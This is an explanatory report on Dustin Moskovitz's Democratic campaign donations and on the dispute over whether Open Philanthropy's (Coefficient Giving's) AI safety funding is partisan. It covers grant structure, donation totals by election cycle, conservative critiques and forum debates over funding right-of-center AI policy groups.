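# Dustin Moskovitz's Democratic donations and the perceived partisanship of Open Philanthropy's AI policy funding

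## Who controls the money and what Moskovitz has given to Democrats

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on catastrophic risk from AI, meaning global-scale harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction. Most of the money it directs belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook in 2004 and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. The couple are also among the largest donors to Democratic election campaigns. Critics on the right argue that this makes the AI policy work a partisan project. Some people inside the AI safety community complain that the donors' politics kept money away from conservative groups. Both complaints depend on who decides which grants to fund and what Moskovitz has given to politicians.

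### How a grant gets made

Moskovitz and Tuna founded their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. Its early partner was GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Open Philanthropy grew out of that partnership and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from before the renaming, describes Good Ventures as having no employees and relying on Open Philanthropy's research and recommendations. It also lists the couple as providing most of the money for grants and for Open Philanthropy's operating costs.

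Open Philanthropy's staff typically find an organization, investigate it and recommend a grant to a donor, usually Good Ventures, which may decline the recommendation. If the donor agrees, the money comes from the donor's foundation or another legal vehicle. *Our Structure*, published under the organization's new name, Coefficient Giving, describes the same arrangement: most staff work for two entities that make no grants, and the grants come from the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity or an affiliated advocacy organization.

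Saying "Open Philanthropy funded X" can therefore mislead, because it links Moskovitz to the money even if another donor gave it. The absence of a grant is even harder to interpret. Staff may have thought little of the group, or they may have liked it but known that Good Ventures would not fund it. The second possibility mattered more after Good Ventures withdrew from some areas in 2024.

The adviser and the donor are linked, though. Tuna chairs both of Coefficient Giving's four-member boards and Moskovitz sits on both, so the couple hold half the seats. Tuna also chairs Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's press release on the renaming. It is accurate to call Coefficient Giving "Moskovitz-backed", but a claim about a particular grant still needs to name whoever paid for it.

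Outside donors have become more important. When Coefficient Giving (2025) announced its new name on November 18, 2025, it presented the change as part of a push to advise more funders, and it turned its program areas into pooled funds open to other donors. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 up to the announcement. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give over $4 billion since the partnership began. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the outside money at more than $300 million over two years and reported that most of it went to global health, so it is hard to tell from these totals how many donors now fund the AI grants.

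### Charitable money, political money and the Action Fund

US tax law forbids 501(c)(3) charities from supporting or opposing candidates for office. That rule covers the Good Ventures Foundation and the charities it funds, including research institutes and think tanks that work on AI policy. The couple's political donations are personal and go to candidates, party committees and super PACs. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Donors to these committees normally appear by name in Federal Election Commission (FEC) records.

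The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, now the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, is an affiliated organization that sits between the two streams. It is a 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organization, which may lobby freely and do some election work as long as elections are not its main purpose. Its donors get no tax deduction. Open Philanthropy wanted this kind of flexibility early on. When explaining why it chose to operate as a limited liability company, it wrote that a private foundation's structure would have restricted staff time on 501(c)(4) grants, and gave non-political housing advocacy as an example of what it hoped to support.

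The Action Fund is not small. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists expenses of $58.6 million in 2024. Its openly political gifts are a much smaller matter, and the known ones have little to do with AI. InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, a profile from a conservative watchdog, calls it Open Philanthropy's "political arm" and records $2 million to Real Justice PAC in 2018 and 2019, along with $1.2 million to the racial justice group Color of Change and its PAC in 2017. Criminal justice was the common thread. SomaliScan's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, a tally of campaign records, has just one federal contribution, of $750,000 in October 2019. The rest went to state campaigns, much of it to a 2018 California ballot measure against cruelty to farm animals. (That tally repeats an identical $3 million entry several times on a single day, so its total of $13.95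 million may be too high.)

Neither listing shows a gift from the Action Fund to Future Forward, the super PAC that received most of Moskovitz's recent political money. Kindora, a grants database, does include Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, among the fund's grantees. The fund also hires lobbyists. Legis1 found two disclosures from the firm Kyle House Group on the fund's behalf in 2026, neither of which gave a subject. A critic who wants to connect the philanthropy to politics can therefore point to issue advocacy and some left-of-center PAC gifts from several years ago, but the presidential money came from Moskovitz himself.

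### The donations, cycle by cycle

Before the 2016 election, Moskovitz had given only about $10,000 in political donations, to a Democratic congressional candidate married to another Facebook co-founder, according to InfluenceWatch. In September 2016 he pledged $20 million to defeat Donald Trump (Mount, 2016, *Facebook’s Co-Founder Just Pledged $20 Million to Defeat Donald Trump*). About a month later he added $15 million (Salon, 2016, *Meet the Facebook co-founder whose $35 million bet against Donald Trump*). The recipients included the League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, the labor-backed For Our Future PAC, and Priorities USA, the main super PAC behind Hillary Clinton (The Forward, *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats*). These are announced sums, and the amounts each group received may differ slightly.

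The two of them gave much less for the 2018 midterms. InfluenceWatch's entries for 2017 and 2018 add up to about $7.5 million. The largest were $3 million to MoveOn.org Political Action and $2 million to Senate Majority PAC, which works to elect Democratic senators.

In 2020 Moskovitz gave mainly to Future Forward, a super PAC supporting Joe Biden that saved its television advertising for the end of the campaign. He gave it at least $22 million between the start of September and October 15, according to Fox Business' *Facebook co-founder helps bankroll Silicon Valley anti-Trump ad blitz*. The database LittleSis lists $46.9 million in donations from him to Future Forward up to early 2024. *DustinBucks* (Schleifer, 2024), a story for the news outlet Puck, puts his giving for the whole 2020 cycle at more than $50 million, and up to $100 million including "dark money", which is political spending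 through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The higher figure comes from people Schleifer does not identify.

The reported figures for 2024 appear to conflict. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), published in the conservative Daily Signal, repeats a Financial Times figure of $38 million from Moskovitz to Future Forward, which by then was supporting Kamala Harris. In September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a gift of $3 million. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles FEC records, credited him with $51 million for the cycle, according to GoLocalProv's *Elon Musk Tops List of 2024 Political Donors*, which made him the second-largest donor to Democrats, behind Michael Bloomberg.

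These figures can all be right. Fortune's covered money reported by September, before the most expensive weeks of the campaign, and $38 million to one super PAC fits within a $51 million total, leaving $13 million for all other recipients. The Financial Times figure is therefore credible, but not as a total of everything he gave. Another article that month, Fortune (2024), reported that Moskovitz had given more than $55 million to Democrats "over the past four years", a period that began in autumn 2020. Adding that figure to the totals for either election would count some gifts twice.

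These totals are all minimums. Future Forward has a sister nonprofit, Future Forward USA Action, that does not disclose its donors. Sludge (2026) traced $173 million of that nonprofit's money for the 2024 election to three other nonprofits, which do not disclose their donors either. The filings do not show whether any of that money came from Moskovitz.

None of these listings includes a Republican candidate or committee among Moskovitz's recipients. Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election* noted that OpenSecrets classed only two of the year's ten biggest donors as "solidly Democratic/liberal", and Moskovitz was one of them. That label describes where most of the money went, so it doesn't rule out a small donation to a Republican, though there is no sign of one.

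By the 2026 cycle, AI had its own super PACs. The Public First network backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, with one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network's lead super PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one early in the year. The network was an obvious place for Moskovitz to give if he wanted to support AI safety candidates under his own name. Public First's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its FEC filing for April through June, itemizes $3.4 million from eight people. Six worked at the AI company Anthropic, one at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind. Moskovitz was not among them, and he is also missing from the named donors to the wider network in Citation Needed's *Public First*.

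That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the network's parent, Public First Action, is another 501(c)(4). Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million, but its other backers are not public. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, criticized this arrangement in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Public records up to June 2026 show no gifts from Moskovitz to the AI safety super PACs, but they would not show a gift to the parent. One network's filings also don't cover any gifts he made elsewhere in 2026, such as to party committees.

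| Cycle | Amount | Main recipients | Party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $35 million (announced) | League of Conservation Voters Victory Fund, For Our Future, Priorities USA | Democratic or allied | Salon; The Forward |
| 2018 | About $7.5 million, with Tuna | MoveOn.org Political Action, Senate Majority PAC, Real Justice PAC | Democratic or allied | InfluenceWatch |
| 2020 | More than $50 million; up to $100 million with undisclosed gifts | Future Forward | Democratic | Schleifer |
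| 2024 | $51 million | Future Forward ($38 million) | Democratic | GoLocalProv; Lucas |
| 2026, to June 30 | No disclosed gift to the Public First network; overall total not established | None identified | None identified | Public First; Citation Needed |

### The reasons he has given

Moskovitz gave his longest explanation in a 2016 essay, "Compelled to Act". He and Tuna wrote that they had "reservations about anyone using large amounts of money to influence elections" but had decided to do it anyway. Moskovitz told CNBC, in remarks quoted by JTA, that the stakes were "extremely high" and that the rhetoric of the Republican convention had pushed the couple to "get off the sidelines". Their giving was aimed at Trump more than at the Republican Party's whole program. The Forward, citing Politico, reported that Democratic officials feared Moskovitz would stop supporting them once Trump was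 gone.

That fear has never been tested, because Trump was the Republican nominee in 2016, 2020 and 2024, the three cycles in which Moskovitz gave tens of millions. In 2018, when Trump was in office but not on the ballot, the couple gave a fraction as much. The pattern fits opposition to Trump at least as well as it fits party loyalty, though the difference may not matter much to a Republican congressional office deciding whether to trust a grantee.

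AI policy is not among these stated reasons, and the giving began years before AI regulation was an issue in a presidential race. The closest link comes from February 2024, when, according to Schleifer, Biden met Moskovitz at a San Francisco hotel, officially to discuss AI safety. Schleifer believed the real purpose was to secure another round of large donations, and shortly afterward the couple gave the Biden campaign at least $929,000. Moskovitz said only that he and Tuna were excited to meet the president and thank him for his work. None of this shows that he gave in order to shape AI policy, but critics can reasonably point out that a very large Democratic donor discussed AI safety with a Democratic president whose campaign hoped for his money.

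### The political total beside the AI grants

The disclosed or announced donations from 2016 through 2024 total a little over $140 million, or about $190 million using Schleifer's upper figure for 2020. The couple's charitable giving through Coefficient Giving had passed $4 billion by November 2025, across more than a dozen causes. The political donations equal between 3.5 and 5 percent of that $4 billion. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* has since put the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion.

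AI safety accounts for only a minority of that $4 billion, so the political donations are larger relative to the AI grants than to the philanthropy as a whole. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's funding for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, at $36 million. Moskovitz gave slightly more than that to Future Forward in the 2024 cycle alone. Such comparisons require counting political donations and grants separately. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a figure of $611 million that the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, attributes to a wider network of donors, but that figure combines donations to candidates with grants to AI safety organizations.

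## Criticism from the right, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Politico published one of the first widely read attacks on Open Philanthropy's AI network in Washington. The attack did not come from the right, and most of the critics Politico quoted were worried about civil rights and corporate power. A conservative newswire brought up the donors' party when it retold the story. By 2025, the White House's AI adviser was accusing the network of partisanship.

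### The Horizon fellows

Politico's report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of experts in AI or biosecurity while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits cover government salaries in this way. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Horizon's founders ran the program as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they set up their own organization.

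More than a dozen fellows had placements by the time of the report. Four worked for senators who played a large part in AI legislation: the Democrats Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Others went to the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and to two congressional committees that handle AI bills. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among the things fellows would do.

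Politico's sources complained that the fellows, along with the think tanks Open Philanthropy funded, would steer Congress toward speculative threats to human survival and away from bias, misinformation and privacy. They also objected to the network's ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy had also given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Many people in the network favored licenses for developers of advanced AI, and critics thought only a few rich companies could cope with a licensing system. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

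Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He rejected the idea that money motivated the funders, and argued that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic while sparing smaller rivals. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

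The answer on screening is only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". It also promised ideological diversity and said it did not expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. A program that selects for interest in these risks will probably end up with more people who believe in them than a random draw of technologists would, even though interest is not the same as belief. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

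The Daily Caller News Foundation, a newswire tied to the conservative Daily Caller, added party politics to the story in its own version. It described Open Philanthropy as backed by a left-wing billionaire and cited OpenSecrets for the couple's overwhelmingly Democratic donations. Nearly everything else in the article came from Politico. The added facts were accurate, but they concerned the donors rather than anything a fellow had done. The article also reported that two of the senators with fellows were Republicans.

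Critics on the left drew a different conclusion from the same facts, and a good part of the Democratic coalition did not seem to regard the fellowship as a Democratic operation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that licensing "concentrates existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, compared the network to the one former Google chief Eric Schmidt built in Washington. Civil rights groups organized a rival briefing on Capitol Hill, which Democratic senator Cory Booker attended.

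Some facts did lend themselves to a partisan reading. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring, to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Matheny and Jeff Alstott, the RAND researcher behind a detailed licensing proposal, had both come from the Biden White House. But Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers "of both parties", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley was already co-sponsoring a licensing framework with Blumenthal. The complaint that holds up is about disclosure, and it would be fair whichever party the funder supported. A funder with strong views on AI and financial ties to AI companies was paying people who helped write AI law, and the public had little way of knowing.

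### Sacks and the funding map

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Donald Trump's AI and crypto czar, repeatedly blamed left-wing effective altruist billionaires for the push to regulate AI while he was in office. He did so often enough that *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode*, a hostile essay on LessWrong, questioned whether his latest podcast remarks about an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex" were worth answering.

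In November 2025 Sacks went further and argued that this money had produced Americans' distrust of AI. The Fortune story *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) described his post on X about a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", with Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the crypto exchange FTX, among its backers. As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and a map of AI risk organizations by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies technology and the media.

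The poll is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's money shaped American opinion, because China and the United States differ in far more than their exposure to its grantees, and the comparison doesn't show American opinion changing as the money arrived. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not extinction. A successful propaganda campaign about extinction should have left the public more worried about it.

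Weiss-Blatt's work is more substantial. She documented hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to a few donors: Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest. But her headline figure of more than $1 billion depends a good deal on what she counts. In an earlier post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, she wrote that two existing summaries had counted $500 million and $883 million. She reached about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion by adding $665 million held by the Future of Life Institute. That money came from a cryptocurrency gift by Buterin, so Moskovitz accounts for less of the early total than Sacks implies.

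Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 update puts the total at about $2.88 billion, with about 71 percent, or roughly $2 billion, from Coefficient Giving. Part of the total is projected money, which cannot have influenced anyone yet, so the increase since 2025 does not represent a single year's spending. Even after a large discount for the projections, Coefficient Giving clearly dominates the field, which is the map's most useful finding. The map does not establish that the groups coordinate. Weiss-Blatt calls the ecosystem "top down", while Adelstein thinks that hundreds of labs, nonprofits and blogs with similar vocabulary are more fragmented than that. Readers also cannot infer from a funding total which party the work favors.

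An Open Philanthropy spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum", and that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. This was a reasonable answer to the charge of hostility to technology, but it was weak on left-wing bias because the spokesperson did not mention Moskovitz's donations or cite any conservative grantee.

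### The Bull Moose Project's $611 million

In *The $43 Billion Machine*, which its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* dates to late April, the conservative Bull Moose Project tried to quantify the charge of partisanship. The report describes a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic. According to its executive summary, the network has given more than $611 million in political donations, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats, and Moskovitz gave $135 million of the total, none of it to Republicans.

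The figure of $135 million from Moskovitz, with none going to Republicans, fits the public record, but it is only about 22 percent of $611 million. The other $476 million must come from other people, and the summary lists three: LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Bankman-Fried.

Hoffman and Hastings are major Democratic donors, but it is not obvious why their donations belong in a total about AI safety. Both men have connections to one AI company, Anthropic. Hastings joined its board in 2025. Hoffman publicly took its side in its clash with the Trump administration that October, as Fortune reported. The summary credits both men with helping to build the network's "front groups" but does not identify any grant from either to an AI safety organization. Without such grants, their donations are weak evidence that AI safety funding is tied to Democratic giving.

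If 99.8 percent of $611 million went to Democrats, only about $1.2 million went to anyone else. But Bankman-Fried said in a November 2022 interview that he had given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats and had kept the Republican donations hidden. His FTX colleague Ryan Salame gave more than $20 million to Republicans under his own name and later pleaded guilty to a campaign finance offense. Either amount would exceed $1.2 million. The Bull Moose Project may have counted only disclosed donations in Bankman-Fried's name. That would be defensible, but the summary doesn't mention it, and the omission matters because the report repeatedly criticizes dark money.

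It is also unclear what the 99.8 percent measures. In the summary, it is a share of the whole network's political giving. In the press release *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, the group's president, Buzzetti, applies it only to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a group that excludes Moskovitz and Hoffman. The New York Post, in a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, applied it to the candidates who received money. Unless the same figure came up by coincidence, the researchers calculated at most one of these.

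The $43 billion in the title consists of $5.9 billion already spent and $37.8 billion in pledges, so about 86 percent of the total has not yet been given. Coefficient Giving's grants make up $3.9 billion of the amount already spent. Buzzetti described all of the spending as "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", which would count every grant Coefficient Giving has made for global health as a partisan donation.

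The rest of the summary is mainly about Anthropic's fight with the administration, including Trump's ban on federal use of its products, the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and the company's lawsuit in response. It also attributes AI bills in several Republican-led states to the network and mentions the fellows in Senate offices and federal agencies again. The Bull Moose Project wants Congress to override state AI laws, so it has a policy stake in discrediting the people who support them, which is a reason to check its arithmetic. The arithmetic supports a narrower finding than the headline, namely that the field's largest donor gives only to Democrats and their allies.

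### Partisanship and commercial interest

Many of these attacks claim both that Moskovitz's money serves the Democratic Party and that it raises the value of his stake in Anthropic, by frightening the public and then winning rules that hurt Anthropic's competitors. The two accusations require different evidence, and the motives they allege can conflict. For example, a Republican law that favored Anthropic would serve the alleged commercial motive but work against the partisan one.

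The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes both arguments about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which receives money from Coefficient Giving and pays reporters an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supports. The article lists Moskovitz's donations to defeat Trump, then presents his Anthropic shares as the motive for the funding. Tarbell says that donors have no involvement, that independent judges score applications, and that its staff never see a story before publication. The Dossier replies that choosing which pitches get money is itself a form of editorial power. That is fair, and it is true of every organization that funds journalism. But the article does not name any Tarbell-funded story that helped a Democrat.

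Bass (2026), a long post on X by the commentator Kevin Bass, doesn't mention the Democrats. He claims that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock that grew in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that this stock is most of its portfolio. He thinks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, depends too much on that wealth to judge Anthropic independently. His valuation is unconfirmed, and his conclusion that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" doesn't follow, because by his own account the money comes from a shareholder's foundation.

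The critics exaggerated a real problem. Moskovitz's 2023 promise means he will not keep the gains, but a foundation whose budget grows with Anthropic's share price still has an interest in Anthropic doing well, and so do the groups it funds. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced in October that some of the proceeds would pay for malaria nets. This is consistent with the promise and slightly weakens the link between the gains and AI grantees. Bringing in other funders would not necessarily remove the problem because, as TNW pointed out, the money from founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all comes from the same few companies.

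The critics' best argument about partisanship rests on who funds the field and doesn't require a conspiracy. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* quotes Jordan Schachtel's short version, that effective altruism has a "structural problem" with conservatives because "its donor class is all Bay Area progressives." He is wrong about "all", since the donor Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, but right about the structure. Most of the field's money comes through one grantmaker, whose main funders are major Democratic donors with a veto over their foundation's grants. Some of the money has paid for people who work on AI bills. Grantees therefore have a reason not to annoy the donors, even without instructions, and a Republican office has a reason to ask who is paying before it takes advice.

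That argument justifies suspicion, but it doesn't show that any particular piece of advice was partisan. To show that, critics would need cases in which a grantee changed a position to suit Democrats or turned people away for being Republican. Buzzetti claims that these organizations "have blocked the hiring of Republicans", but his press release gives no example. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls the field "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and relies largely on the past views of individual researchers, such as one who had called for special censorship measures against Trump. Those views are relevant to judging the researchers who held them, but they aren't evidence about the donors or the hundreds of other people they fund.

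Republican members of Congress have taken little official action on these criticisms. Bass called for a congressional investigation, but there is no public sign that a Republican-led committee has opened one into Coefficient Giving's AI grants, issued a subpoena or held a hearing about Moskovitz's role. The closest step was a letter Senator Ted Cruz sent to the Justice Department in November 2024 about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group that Open Philanthropy had funded, but he was asking about foreign influence rather than Democratic money.

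### Who spread the attacks in 2026

The criticism became much louder in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a thread on X that drew more than 170 million views. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described an online panic as people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. A backlash against AI safety groups followed within days. The White House joined in, reposting a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism". At the end of October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an article in the conservative Stanford Review, alleged that effective altruists had planned the push for a slowdown in advance, through a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits.

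In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the reaction. He was not a neutral observer, since he wrote for Model Republic, a publication linked to the AI industry watchdog the Midas Project. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks, then sorted their posts into nine themes, including effective altruism as a "doomer cult", AI safety as part of the "woke left", and criticism of METR. Each theme had circulated for a while before Coxon resigned and spiked right afterward.

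Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the administration. Johnston lists Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, two political groups with industry links, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the White House, and the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The pattern is suggestive, but Johnston picked the accounts because they were spreading these arguments, so his sample can't show how much of the wider conservative distrust began with them. Shared interests could also have produced the burst of posts without coordination.

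Model Republic's later investigation, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, came closer to showing payment. It traced tracking links in posts by more than 80 influencers to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays per click or action. At least two dozen of the company's campaigns concerned AI, and some of the articles they promoted attacked "AI doomers" or called Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". One post disclosed that it was an ad and named Build American AI, whose director, Nathan Leamer, had appeared in the same New York Post article as the Bull Moose figures. Other campaigns promoted articles by Schachtel, a senior policy adviser at Innovation Council Action. Urban Legend declined to comment. Schachtel's job is a good reason to read him warily, but his point about the donors rests on public records.

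Industry money also doesn't explain all of the hostility. Johnston acknowledged that well-funded groups were trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. He found heavy posting from commentators with no known industry ties, including Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, and from a few people on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, who think safety fears are industry hype. Some conservative objections also have nothing to do with elections. An essay from the magazine Compact, which Pirate Wires (2026) republished in July, would presumably have been just as critical if Moskovitz had never donated to Democrats. It attacks effective altruism for giving strangers the same moral claim on us as our own children, and warns that the movement's utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity".

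## Whether Good Ventures would fund right-of-center AI policy groups

Some people in the AI safety community complained that Good Ventures would not fund AI policy groups that argue from conservative premises or speak mainly to conservatives. They argued publicly with Open Philanthropy's staff and Moskovitz, mostly in comment threads on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the early debate about AI risk took place. Open Philanthropy eventually conceded part of the complaint.

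### The 2024 withdrawal

In June 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced on the forum that Good Ventures would leave "a handful of sub-causes" that made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and would by default stop expanding into new causes. Berger gave only one example of the sub-causes, research on whether digital minds might deserve moral consideration. Commenters worked out some of the others, including the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. The announcement did not mention right-of-center AI policy.

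The sums were small, but the withdrawal made a recommendation from Open Philanthropy less likely to lead to funding. According to one critic, Good Ventures had until then approved almost all of them. When a commenter asked whether staff could still fund what they thought most effective, Berger said that he and they would face "somewhat more constraints". Pressed further, he agreed that the affected share of their best grants was "non-trivial" and said that "huge" was a judgment call. He also called the dependence on one funder a structural risk, especially in the work on catastrophic risks. Donors often turn down worthy causes, but when one foundation supplies most of a field's money, its preferences can determine whether a type of organization exists.

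### Habryka's accusation

The critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Soon after the withdrawal, he wrote there that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He blamed Moskovitz, who he said was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything "right-coded". He also predicted that policy groups funded by Open Philanthropy would avoid the right, because a group that engaged with conservatives "might just lose all of their funding".

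That prediction goes well beyond the accusation, because a foundation can refuse to fund conservative think tanks and still be happy for its nonpartisan grantees to meet with Republicans often.

Habryka had pieced the claim together from things he had heard, and he labeled the whole comment as speculation, although he was confident of the broad trends. He also had a grievance, because Lightcone had lost its Open Philanthropy funding. He said that Open Philanthropy's staff could not discuss their limits freely, because doing so might embarrass Moskovitz. He turned out to be at least partly right about the lack of disclosure, but this point also made his accusation hard to disprove, since the staff's silence would count in its favor.

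Another commenter, who was less bothered than Habryka by organizations "playing politics", agreed with him on this point and suggested asking what percentage of the staff is Republican whenever somebody launches a "bipartisan" initiative. The commenter acknowledged that a staff that was 90 percent Democrats could sometimes do real bipartisan work, but suspected that many such groups had few Republican contacts and only a cursory understanding of what Republicans think.

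The question is sensible, because anyone can call a project bipartisan. But nobody in the exchange gave staff figures for any grantee, and such figures would be only a proxy. A group might have few Republican employees because few apply, and it might still persuade Republican members of Congress to sponsor a bill.

The argument resurfaced on the Effective Altruism Forum later in 2024, with poor evidence on both sides. One senior figure in the movement replied to the accusation only with "This is false." Someone else offered a conservative-leaning think tank in Norway as a counterexample, which Habryka fairly dismissed as irrelevant to American politics. He then had o1-preview, an OpenAI model, search a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants for exceptions. He concluded that there were probably no public ones, though he admitted that the check was imperfect.

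### Muehlhauser's reply

Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI policy team, gave a much fuller answer in November 2024, shortly after Trump won re-election. He wrote that reducing catastrophic risk from AI through policy was not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that almost all the American work Open Philanthropy funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. He acknowledged that most people in AI policy, whether or not Open Philanthropy funded them, were personally left-of-center and had more contacts on that side. He therefore considered work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected", and his team regularly recommended right-of-center opportunities to several funders.

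He did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. A forum user named Jason asked what readers should make of the omission. Jason did not object to donors declining work that conflicted with their values, but he thought a funder this important to a field should disclose such a limit so that other people could adjust. Someone who cared about a niche that Good Ventures would not fund might do more good by earning money to donate to it than by working in it.

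Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and called them "pretty far from" what Habryka had alleged. Another reader asked which kinds he meant, but apparently got no answer.

He also thought the limit should make little difference to anyone's plans. He said other donors had millions of dollars, "maybe tens of millions", available for right-of-center work. His team had searched for years and found only a few proposals that seemed likely enough to reduce catastrophic risk, so he saw a shortage of good opportunities rather than money. He thought anyone who wanted to start a right-of-center group should do so and apply for funding.

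Muehlhauser's statement is the best evidence in the dispute, because he worked on the grants and was admitting something awkward about his main donor. Good Ventures did have a limit, but Habryka had probably exaggerated it. It is impossible to tell by how much without knowing which kinds of advocacy the limit ruled out.

Habryka replied that the other donors were a poor substitute. Muehlhauser had written in the same post that these donors "decline most of our recommendations". A conservative group that could not get Good Ventures money therefore had to rely on donors who usually said no. Habryka thought this meant much less funding and gave founders a strong reason not to work with the right.

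Muehlhauser answered that his team had "consistently been able to help such work find funding". Both men could be right, because a high refusal rate doesn't by itself mean that most groups go without funding. If Open Philanthropy showed each proposal to four donors who each independently turned down 60 percent, 87 percent of proposals would still find at least one backer. Real donors don't decide independently, though, and one backer may not cover a whole budget.

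The disagreement about the shortage is harder to settle. If people on the right expect a refusal, they won't start organizations or apply, and a grantmaker will then see few good proposals and conclude that a lack of money isn't the problem. Habryka thought that Open Philanthropy had little exposure to most of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. He also expected its judgment to be less reliable wherever Good Ventures had strong feelings about reputation, because the staff needed to stay aligned with their largest donor. The years of searching partly address this concern, but the search took place in a field whose contacts were mostly on the left, as Muehlhauser had just said.

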